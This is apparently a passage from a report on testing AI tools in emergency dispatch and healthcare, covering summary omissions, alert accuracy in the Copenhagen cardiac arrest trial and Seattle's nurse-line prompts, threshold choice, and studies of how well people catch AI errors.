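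These systems are weakest at detecting omissions. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that *VeriFact* can't detect them at all, because it checks only the claims in the summary. People still have to decide what an operator needs to know, but once they have listed those facts, a tester can use an entailment model to check whether the summary implies each one.

Before relying on any evaluator, an organisation can test it on summaries that people have checked and then altered. They might change a dose in one summary, add an examination that never happened to another and delete an allergy from a third. The evaluator's detection rate for each kind of error and its false alarms on unaltered summaries show its value much better than its agreement with average scores does.

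### Omissions caused by the instruction

A model may leave out a fact because it was instructed to focus on something else. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans. Each included a lung nodule (a small growth that needs follow-up) and an unrelated finding that could be life-threatening, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air collapses a lung.

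When Shin asked four models for all significant findings, they reported the dangerous one almost every time. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. None of the models mentioned it when told to report only the nodule. In that last case they could be said to have followed instructions, but a request for a detailed work-up is ordinary and doesn't forbid a warning.

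More capable models did not always do better. On a subset of 24 descriptions, GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding in answer to the narrower requests, while Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases. GPT-5 often reached its output limit on the work-up request, which left only nine usable comparisons for that request. Models may therefore differ greatly in how often they mention dangerous findings, and a centre can't tell from a general benchmark score how often its own model will do so.

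The length of the answer seemed to matter too. A single narrow question produced the shortest answers and the most omissions, and the danger reappeared in some models' answers when further questions led to longer ones. A dispatch centre that asks for a two-line summary of "the patient's main complaint" may have the same problem. In the Elm Street call, that instruction would focus the summary on the collapsed husband and leave no obvious place for the daughter's headache. The centre can test for this by running the same transcripts twice, once with its normal instructions and once with a request for everything that could affect anyone's safety. If an important fact appears only in the second output, the model was able to report it but the normal instructions suppressed it.

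Shin also tested a remedy in which a second model read the original description and the narrow report, then looked for critical findings that the report had left out. It found all 24 omissions and raised three false alerts on 24 matched descriptions without a second danger. By the rule of three, a perfect result on 24 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 12%. Shin made up the descriptions, other language models judged the answers, and any doctor would recognise the hidden dangers. A remark about lighting a heater is much easier to miss. Still, an open-ended second review looks for the errors that claim-checking systems overlook, so it is worth testing on a centre's own calls.

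### True statements that change a decision

A summary can also mislead when everything in it is true and no single crucial fact is missing. Suppose a mother tells a social worker that she missed three appointments because her employer had changed her shifts, and that she phoned ahead each time. A summary that says only that she missed three appointments is true but misleading. Raters would count the missing explanation as an omission only if they had put it on their list, and they may not have thought to.

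Alessa and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, compared the sentiment of sources with that of their AI summaries. The sentiment changed in 22% of cases on average. In another 6%, the summary gave too much weight to the beginning of the source. That could matter in summaries of emergency calls, because a frightened caller may mention the most important fact last.

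They also tested the effect on readers. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries of positive reviews said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The article's headline also mentions a 60% hallucination rate, but the similar figure in the research paper comes from questions about events after the models' training data ended, not from summaries. Choosing headphones is very different from deciding whether a child is safe, so the size of the effect may be different in child protection work. Still, the experiment shows that a summary can change what people decide to do, which a score for factual accuracy would not measure.

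An organisation can test this directly by giving some caseworkers the full interview and others the summary for each case, and asking both what they would do next. Each caseworker can read half of the cases in full and the other half as summaries, so that nobody sees a case twice and remembers it. With 50 decisions based on full interviews and 50 based on summaries, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 10 percentage points, so the test needs several hundred decisions to detect a modest effect. If the summaries consistently lead to harsher or more lenient decisions, the raters can go back to those interviews, find the facts that made the difference and add them to the list.

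## Testing alerts and flags

Scoring an alert is quicker than scoring a summary, but finding out whether the alert was right can be harder. The recording often isn't enough to tell, so testers need to know what the crew or the hospital found. They also have to follow up calls that raised no alert, because they can't calculate the tool's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) without counting the cases it missed.

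A good test needs many real cases, not just many calls. If a tool flags 17 of 20 cardiac arrests, its measured sensitivity is 85%, but the true figure could be from about 62% to 97%. With 1,110 arrests and the same measured sensitivity, the range narrows to about 83% to 87%.

### The Copenhagen trial

The most informative test of a live alert is *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), which studied emergency calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. A machine-learning model analysed each call as it happened and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a set threshold, the system flagged the call and randomly either showed the alert to the dispatcher or hid it. A dispatcher who saw an alert could ignore it or follow the protocol, which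 was to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once.

The researchers then linked the calls to the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry, which records confirmed arrests. This also let them identify the arrests the model had missed.

The model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were cardiac arrests. It flagged 85.0% of the arrests (its sensitivity), compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. It left 97.4% of the other calls unflagged (its specificity), compared with 99.6% for the dispatchers.

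### Why most of the alerts were false

Even with a specificity of 97.4%, the model raised many false alerts, because it wrongly flagged 2.6% of a very large number of ordinary calls. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, so they may differ slightly from the trial's own.

| | Cardiac arrest | Other call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 944 | 4,366 | 5,310 |
| No alert | 166 | 163,573 | 163,739 |
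| Total | 1,110 | 167,939 | 169,049 |

The positive predictive value was 944 ÷ 5,310, or about 18%. More than four out of five alerts were false, even though the model classified about 97% of all calls correctly.

The predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are real, depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of calls that are real cases. In Copenhagen, 0.66% of calls were cardiac arrests. If a vendor tested the same model on recordings in which half the calls were cardiac arrests, 97% of its alerts would be real. A buyer should therefore ask for sensitivity and specificity and recalculate the predictive value with the centre's own base rate.

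By the same calculation, halving the Copenhagen model's false alerts would have raised its predictive value to 30%. Finding every arrest without adding false alerts would have increased it only to 20%.

### Why showing the alerts made little difference

The main comparison covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the model had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when the system hid it. The difference was not statistically significant (P = .15). Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest in both groups, and they gave CPR instructions about equally often.

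The counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7, so the alerts may have helped. But the benefit was clearly smaller than expected from the model's advantage in sensitivity.

Part of the explanation is that the comparison included only cardiac arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of those without help. That left room for an improvement of at most 9.5 points, but Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, because the model had outperformed dispatchers by about that much in an earlier study.

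Dispatchers also didn't always act on the alerts. They failed to recognise 22 arrests even though the alert was on the screen. They recognised other arrests an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after a hidden alert. The researchers concluded that they should have given dispatchers more training.

However, the dispatchers had reasons to be sceptical. Of the 2,581 alerts shown to them, 2,122 were false, and most of the true ones were for arrests they would have recognised anyway. Of the 2,661 alerts hidden from dispatchers, only 32, or 1 in 83, were for an eligible arrest that the dispatcher failed to recognise. Some of the others might still have helped a dispatcher recognise an arrest sooner.

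Finally, the same dispatchers handled both groups. They may have learned from the alerts to recognise arrests better without them, which would have reduced the measured difference. The trial can't show how much each of these explanations contributed.

### What it would take to obey every alert

If dispatchers had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised the 54 arrests they missed, 22 with alerts and 32 without. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances to calls that were not cardiac arrests, about 28 for each additional arrest recognised.

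The 1,519 is much lower than the 4,283 false alerts among the randomised calls because most of the calls with false alerts apparently received the full response anyway. The 1,519 would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7%, but the protocol also required a physician-staffed vehicle, and a service usually has fewer of those to spare.

Patients can die even when their arrest is recognised. If recognition raised the chance of survival by 5 percentage points (an invented figure), recognising the 54 arrests would mean about 2.7 more survivors, with more than 560 ambulances sent for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how busy the service is, since an unnecessary journey does little harm on a quiet night but may delay help for another patient on a busy one.

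Dispatchers can respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient is awake and breathing normally, rather than simply obeying or ignoring it. If this takes 15 seconds, doing it for all 5,242 randomised alerts would take about 22 hours, or 24 minutes for each of the 54 arrests. That is much better than sending 28 ambulances, provided that the answers reveal the arrest. They won't always, because callers often mistake the gasping of a cardiac arrest for breathing.

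### Silence does not rule out an emergency

The model raised no alert for 166 of the arrests it processed, or about 15%. The absence of an alert lowers the chance that a call is a cardiac arrest from about 1 in 150 to about 1 in 1,000. But a dispatcher who stopped asking about breathing when no alert appeared could miss some of those arrests.

The real gap was larger because the servers were too small for the workload, and the model processed only 74.7% of the calls the centre received. The failures affected arrests and other calls equally, so the system could have flagged only about 64% of all arrests (74.7% × 85.0%). Dispatchers couldn't tell from the screen whether the model had found nothing, the trial had hidden an alert or the system was down. A live tool should at least show when it isn't working.

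The model may also have missed the same arrests as the dispatchers. In the trial, dispatchers recognised 600 of the 654 flagged arrests, or 92%. At that rate, they would have recognised 866 of all 944 arrests that the model flagged. That is slightly more than the 860 they recognised in total, so they would have recognised none of the 166 that the model missed. Calls that the trial excluded may have been different, so this is only suggestive. Still, a centre should measure how often the tool flags cases that its dispatchers miss, since a tool that misses the same calls adds little protection.

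### Research since the trial

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a review of research up to October 2025 by Puticiu, Pop and colleagues (2025), states that the Copenhagen trial "further validated" real-time support for dispatchers. The trial's main result does not justify that description, but the trial did confirm the model's accuracy, with a sensitivity of 85.0% in live use compared with 84.1% on recordings of 108,607 earlier calls. The test on recordings gave an accurate estimate of how often the model would recognise an arrest, but it did not show whether dispatchers would do better with the model's alerts.

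The review also describes an observational study of 851 cardiac arrests, in which a model identified 36% within the first minute and dispatchers 25%. Such comparisons show that software can recognise some arrests sooner than people do, but not how dispatchers would respond to its alerts. The Copenhagen trial still seems to be the only randomised test of a cardiac arrest alert on live emergency calls, so there is no good evidence yet on whether a newer model or better training would change the result.

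### Seattle's prompts to send callers to a nurse

Seattle's fire department uses prompts that can make a response less urgent, unlike the Copenhagen alert, which could only make it more urgent. Since December 2023, software from the Danish company Corti has analysed the city's medical 911 calls and suggested that dispatchers transfer some of them to a nurse line in Texas. American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the line. The nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment or a ride to a clinic, or order an ambulance.

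The harmful error here is a wrong downgrade, which sends someone who urgently needs an ambulance to the nurse line. A predictive value of 18% may be acceptable for a cardiac arrest alert, but even 99% may be too low for a downgrade. Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* gives AMR's figure of about 7,400 transfers in 2024. If 99% of them were appropriate, about 74 people who needed a faster response would still have gone to the nurse line.

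The department justifies the nurse line by pointing to demand. When it launched the line, the Seattle Fire Department (2022) expected to transfer 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year and spare many callers an unnecessary trip to the emergency room. KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026) reported that fire chief Harold Scoggins told the city council the department had a limited number of units and a rapidly rising number of calls. The department introduced the prompts to help dispatchers identify suitable calls more consistently. According to EMS1, dispatchers make the final decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt.

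Critics object that the city cannot show whether this is safe. Callers didn't know that AI was analysing their calls, although the Seattle Fire Department's *2023 Annual Report* briefly mentioned "an AI component" for routing calls. In May 2026, the department had no figures on whether the prompts improved outcomes for callers. Beekman reported in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the department had also exempted ambulances ordered by the nurses from its time standards and stopped tracking how long they took. A presenter at the September council meeting said of a transferred call, "It's gone," according to *Gun violence “crisis” prompts Public Safety Committee to recommend $418,000 consultant* (Steen, 2026).

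The best-known case of harm is that of Pamela Hogan, 71, who in 2022 waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line. She died without receiving care, according to a lawsuit that AMR later settled. The live prompts began the following year, so they can't have contributed, but the case shows what a wrong downgrade could lead to. The same exemption from time standards still applied when the prompts began.

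The prompts seem to have changed what dispatchers do. In its publicity, Corti credited them with a 50% increase in transfers, which the department later corrected to 32%. There was no control group, so other changes may have contributed. If a 32% increase brought the annual total to 7,400, about 1,800 of those transfers were additional. These deserve the closest review because they probably include more borderline cases than the transfers dispatchers were already making.

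An increase in transfers doesn't show that decisions improved. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line more consistently, but he said at a 2025 symposium that they hadn't. He still considered the system validated and wanted to extend it to more serious calls.

The prompts may also work differently for different callers. According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), a 2019 internal memo warned that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race, and the department did not address the warning before using the technology on live calls. Scoggins told the council that the software responds to a caller's words, pace and tone. A stroke, a speech impairment or a strong accent can affect all three, so an evaluation should report the rate of wrong downgrades separately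 for each group.

Experts have called for the department to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation. In September 2026, officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the programme, but gave no details. The department has published an impact assessment for a separate transcription pilot with its emergency crews.

Reviewers will need to find out what happened to people after their transfer. They could look for later 911 calls, ambulance journeys, hospital admissions and deaths within two days, then listen to those calls to judge whether the transfer was wrong. If they followed up 3,000 randomly chosen transfers and found no serious wrong downgrade, the true rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000. Seattle makes that many transfers in about five months, but reviewers can't do this test unless AMR shares its records. The test should also cover callers who gave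 up waiting, because a patient who takes a taxi to hospital won't appear in the ambulance data.

### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

In October 2025, a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old student who was holding a crisp packet. The system, made by Omnilert, looks for weapons in security camera footage. In a letter to families, the principal said the school district's security department had reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. But she had also contacted the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Armed officers handcuffed and searched the student before establishing that he had no gun.

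The security department's check was accurate, but it failed to stop the response because the correction did not reach everyone acting on the alert. The check therefore wouldn't count towards the detection rate, d.

This was a workflow problem, and an accuracy test on stored images wouldn't have found it. An organisation can test for it by sending a false alert through the whole chain, having a reviewer cancel it, and timing how long each person takes to learn of the cancellation. The exercise should include people who hear about the alert by phone or radio, since an on-screen notice won't reach them. If police are already on their way, someone must be responsible for calling them and confirming they received the message.

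Guns are also so rare in schools that even an extremely specific system will raise mostly false alerts. Suppose a system with a specificity of 99.999% examines a million images of people holding objects, and only one of the objects is a gun. It would raise about ten false alerts, so even if it detected the gun, only 1 alert in 11 would be real. An unnecessary armed response can injure or kill people, so someone needs to check each alert before police are sent. The check must take only seconds, because a student could be about to shoot.

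### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals have used alerts for it longer than most dispatch centres have used AI. Their experience shows why an organisation should test a tool on its own patients.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a model that Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, had sold to hundreds of US hospitals. The test covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, about 7% of which involved sepsis. At the threshold examined, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83%. It flagged 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those involved sepsis.

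Clinicians also rarely learned anything new from the model's alerts. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or about 1 in 38 flagged stays. As in Copenhagen, this share is a better measure of an alert's usefulness than sensitivity is.

The timing of predictions also affects how accurate a model appears. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) later tested Epic's model on newer stays at the same hospital. Its predictions looked much better when they included those made after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis. When they counted only earlier predictions, the model did no better than chance. Clinicians' actions, such as ordering a blood test, leave traces in the record that a model can use, so it may appear to predict a diagnosis that somebody has already made. A dispatch centre can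 likewise overrate its alerts if it counts those that appear after the dispatcher has started giving CPR instructions.

Newer results are more encouraging. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia in which deaths were about 15% lower, in relative terms, when nurses and doctors received alerts. The alerts used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, not machine learning. An alert can therefore save lives without a sophisticated model if staff respond to it well.

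Software can also reduce false alerts by checking doubtful cases again. *Development and Prospective Implementation of a Large Language Model Based System for Early Sepsis Prediction* (Shashikumar and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a language model that read the clinical notes when an existing sepsis model was uncertain. The combined system detected about 72% of sepsis cases, and about 53% of its alerts were correct. These figures come from the system's developers and from different patients, so they cannot be compared directly with the Michigan results.

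### Setting the threshold

Most alert software produces a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but adds false alerts. The vendor usually chooses a default, but the right setting depends on the centre's base rate, its staff and what they have to do when they get an alert.

A centre can compare thresholds by running the tool on live calls with the alerts hidden and then finding out how each call ended. The invented example below assumes 100,000 calls a year, including 600 cardiac arrests, of which dispatchers recognise 480 without help.

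| Threshold | Alerts | Arrests flagged | Flagged arrests that dispatchers missed | Share of alerts that are real | Extra alerts per extra missed arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 420 | 15 | 42% | 67 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 510 | 35 | 17% | 100 |
| Low | 9,000 | 550 | 41 | 6% | 1,000 |

The last column is the most useful for choosing a threshold. Moving from the medium threshold to the low one adds 6,000 alerts but flags only six more of the arrests that dispatchers missed. If dispatchers spend 15 seconds on each alert, they spend more than four hours for each additional missed arrest flagged, compared with 25 minutes when moving from high to medium. The low threshold's overall average doesn't show this difference, since 9,000 alerts for 41 missed arrests is only 55 minutes each.

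The medium threshold looks best here, but a difference of six arrests could easily be chance, so a centre should combine results from several years or several centres before relying on the difference. The tool also only flags these arrests, and dispatchers may ignore some of the alerts, as they did in Copenhagen.

If an alert automatically sends a crew instead of prompting a question, the 100 alerts that would have taken 25 minutes of questions could send out dozens of ambulances. A single tool can use two thresholds, so that a medium score prompts the dispatcher to ask about breathing again and only a high score triggers a recommendation for an immediate response.

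The threshold for a prompt that makes the response less urgent should be based on the harm of a wrong downgrade. The centre decides how many wrong downgrades it can tolerate, sets the threshold high enough to stay below that number, and accepts that many suitable calls will get no prompt. It can also block the prompt, whatever the score, when the caller mentions certain symptoms, such as chest pain or difficulty breathing. The block protects callers only if the software transcribes those words correctly, so the centre should test it on calls from people with strong accents and on calls with poor lines.

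### Limiting the number of alerts

The total number of alerts matters as well as the accuracy of each type. A centre might approve ten alerts, for things such as gas, weapons and strokes, each of which appears on only 2% of calls. If they occur independently, about 18% of calls will have at least one. The centre should therefore set a limit for all alerts together and weigh each new alert against the existing ones when deciding which to include within that limit.

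Frequency alone doesn't explain why people ignore alerts. The Copenhagen model flagged about 12 calls a day across the whole centre, so an individual dispatcher can't have seen many. But so few alerts were both correct and new to the dispatcher that one might work for months without seeing an alert that changed what they did. Managers can make the useful alerts more visible by telling dispatchers how flagged calls turned out, including those where the alert identified something the dispatcher had missed.

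The system can also remove redundant alerts by cancelling them once the dispatcher has recorded a cardiac arrest or begun CPR instructions. It could also wait to see whether the dispatcher recognises the arrest first, but in Copenhagen the alert came about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest, and a system that waited that long would lose its speed advantage. A centre could test a shorter delay on recordings to see how many alerts it would remove.

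Thresholds may also need to change with the season. Suppose a carbon monoxide alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, and dangerous gas is present in 1 of every 200 calls in winter but only 1 in 2,000 in summer. About 29% of the alerts would be real in winter and 4% in summer. Dispatchers who spend the summer dismissing false gas alerts may keep dismissing them when people start using their heaters again. Raising the threshold in summer would reduce the false alerts but also miss more of the few real cases, so the centre should check how many before raising it.

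## Measuring whether people catch the errors

The model in the Copenhagen trial recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but showing them its alerts made little difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a similar result in a trial where 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual reference sources. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why physicians gained so little from using it.

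An organisation can't tell from a tool's accuracy alone how accurate its operators will be when they use it. It has to test the operators and the tool together.

### Why live corrections don't give the detection rate

Operators can go wrong in two ways when they check an output. They can miss an error, and they can change something that was right. If f is the share of correct outputs that a check spoils, the share of outputs still wrong after the check is

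p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose that a tool makes a serious error in 2% of its outputs and operators catch 80% of those errors. If they never spoil a correct output, 0.4% of outputs are wrong after the check. If they spoil 2% of the correct ones, about 2.4% are wrong, which is more than without the check. Correct outputs greatly outnumber faulty ones, so spoiling even a small share of them can add more errors than the check removes.

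Testing the tool gives p, but the detection rate, d, is harder to measure because live work shows only the errors people caught. If operators corrected 40 errors last month, the tool may have made 50 or 400. An auditor could search for the missed errors, but at an error rate of 1%, finding 60 errors means checking about 6,000 outputs against their sources.

Planting, or "seeding", the errors is much quicker. A tester places known mistakes in outputs before operators review them. If the tester plants 60 and operators catch 42 in time, d is 70%, with a range of about 58% to 80%. The tester measures f from the outputs without seeded errors.

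### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for recording how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

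Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for a mammogram 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

These figures compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping the radiologists. Sánchez adds that the readings had no consequences for patients, and that real systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead even experts, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in routine screening.

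The experiment also shows that an overall score can hide how often people miss the AI's errors. If the suggestions were wrong only 1% of the time, and the inexperienced radiologists behaved as they did in the experiment, they would choose the right category for 79.1% of mammograms. That is almost the same as their score with perfect advice, but they would still choose the wrong category for four out of five mammograms where the suggestion was wrong.

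A smaller study that Sánchez reviews did compare AI support with no support. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. In research on automation bias, such misses are called errors of omission. An organisation that checks only for false statements, and not for missing alerts, would not measure these errors.

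### Checking values that an AI had extracted

Outside radiology, many people who check AI output compare a fact on a screen with its source. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of checking in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, such as a company's emissions for 2020, and the participant had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers planted the wrong values, modelling them on mistakes that a language model had made with the same kind of table.

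The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value. Participants spent about 55 seconds on each table, whether the value was right or wrong. They caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of values that appeared in the table but broke a rule printed on the screen.

Participants also rejected correct values. To check one table, they had to know about two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% accepted its correct value. In a review of real data, most of them would have introduced an error into a correct record.

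Some participants only had to mark a value as wrong, while others also had to type the right one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections, so they let more wrong values through but also rejected fewer right ones. Overall accuracy did not change in a statistical model that accounted for participants' characteristics. A seeded-error test should use the same buttons and forms as the live system, since even a little extra typing can change how many values people mark as wrong.

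### Reviewing text that reads well

An error in a paragraph is harder to isolate than a wrong number in a table. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians could edit every draft before "sending" it, and the researchers then checked whether the errors remained.

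On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Because there were only four faulty drafts, a different choice of errors might have given a much higher or lower miss rate. Even so, the gap between the physicians' opinion of the drafts and how much they missed is large enough to take seriously.

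Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied editing under time pressure, without planting any errors, in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. Ten resident physicians (doctors still in specialist training) at a New York hospital system edited summaries of 100 patients' stays. A physician and an AI tool had each summarized every stay, and the residents did not know which summary was which. They had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary.

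The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions, again without knowing whether a physician or the AI had written the original. They judged that the physician's version had fewer fabrications in 26% of the comparisons and that the AI's had fewer in 9.5%, and they saw no difference in the rest. They rated most of these differences as slight. They also rated the AI versions as more complete.

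The residents may have edited the AI drafts less because those drafts needed fewer changes, and the total number of characters they changed did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary. The fabrications are better evidence of carelessness because they remained after a physician had edited the text.

Even so, the study can't provide a detection rate, because nobody counted the errors before the editing began. If two fabrications remain, the residents may have removed two out of four or 18 out of 20. The tool used models from 2023 and had to fit long records into them by summarising its own summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. A newer tool may produce fewer errors, but people would still have only three minutes to look for them.

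### People who correct or overrule the tool

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a far better result than the physicians achieved with the drafted messages. This may be because speech-recognition errors often produce nonsense, which a reader notices without consulting the source.

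People can also resist a wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Starting in August 2016, software gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records about the family. The county later discovered that a fault had made some database queries wrongly return zero, so the software had displayed some wrong scores.

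The fault amounted to an accidental seeded-error test on real cases, so the workers were not changing their behaviour for a test. They followed the tool's recommendation less often when the displayed score was wrong, even for families whose score made an investigation the default, where rejecting the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

This result has limits too. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and although workers followed the wrong scores less often, that doesn't mean they caught most of them. The "right" score was also only what the model would have calculated from the correct data, which may not match the child's actual risk. Still, the workers were clearly basing their decisions on more than the score.

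Ignoring a tool is sometimes poor judgement. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a tool after seeing it make mistakes, may explain why the Copenhagen dispatchers did not act on some correct alerts, though the trial did not establish the cause.

A person who follows a tool's errors may still do better with it than without it. Sánchez cites a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. The radiologists may still have missed some cancers because the AI missed them, but they found more overall. The rate at which people catch a tool's errors helps an organisation decide how to check its output, but can't show on its own whether the tool is worth having.

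### What separates the results

The table compares the studies of people doing their jobs or similar tasks. "Share wrong" is the share of suggestions, drafts or alerts that contained an error.

| Study | Other information at hand | Share wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | The mammogram | 30% | 20% to 46% rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
| Beck and colleagues | The table beside the AI's value | 57% | 31% to 82% of errors caught, depending on the type |
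| Biro and colleagues | The patient's message | 22% | 33% of faulty drafts caught |
| Small and colleagues | The patient's record, read for ten minutes | Unknown | More fabrications left in the AI text |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | The call and the family's records | Unknown | Wrong scores followed less often than right ones |
| Copenhagen trial | The caller, still on the line | 82% | Some correct alerts ignored |

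The most important difference is probably that the child welfare workers had independent information, from the caller and the family's records. If a score was low because a query had wrongly returned zero, the history that should have raised it might be visible elsewhere on the screen. A nurse who receives only a summary has no comparable information to check it against.

But having the source at hand isn't enough if people can't work out the right answer themselves. The radiologists were looking at the mammograms and still followed the wrong suggestions, and the online participants had the table directly below the wrong value. Almost anyone can compare two numbers, but applying an accounting rule is harder, and the detection rate fell from 82% to 31%. Sánchez suggests a similar explanation for why AI helps doctors find a growth in an image but not reach a diagnosis. A doctor can check a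 marked spot by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. This explanation is plausible, though no trial has tested it.

**Time.** Earlier research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that time pressure and complex tasks may increase reliance on a tool. The New York residents had three minutes per summary, while clinicians in a simulation cited in *For the record* took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. The comparison is rough because the texts were different, but three minutes may not have been enough. More time helps only if people use it to consult the source. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, time spent on the whole task was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, although slower participants did somewhat better after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

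**How often the tool is wrong.** People learn to doubt a tool that is often wrong, as may have happened with the false alerts in Copenhagen. In an experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants bid less for less reliable tools, which also suggests doubt, but willingness to use a tool is different from the ability to find its errors. To test whether early errors would make people more careful, Beck and colleagues made the first three values either all right or all wrong. This made no difference to how well participants did on the other seven.

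None of these experiments included a tool that errs once in a hundred outputs, as many organisations' tools do. People may become less vigilant as errors get rarer, so the detection rates in the table, several of which are already low, could overstate the share of errors people would catch with such a tool.

Experience with the task usually offers some protection against being misled by the AI's errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% when they saw its false findings. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both conditions. Each percentage is based on 30 readings, so the protection may be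 less complete than it looks, and the AI's errors did affect very experienced radiologists in the mammography study.

Knowing about AI is a different kind of experience, and there is less evidence that it helps. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received suggestions with errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The course clearly didn't make them immune to the errors, but the trial included no untrained physicians, so it is unknown whether the course reduced the effect.

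Scepticism about AI may help people catch errors more than knowledge does. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. Selecting staff for scepticism is impractical, but a test that uses only volunteers who like the tool would probably underestimate how sceptical the staff are.

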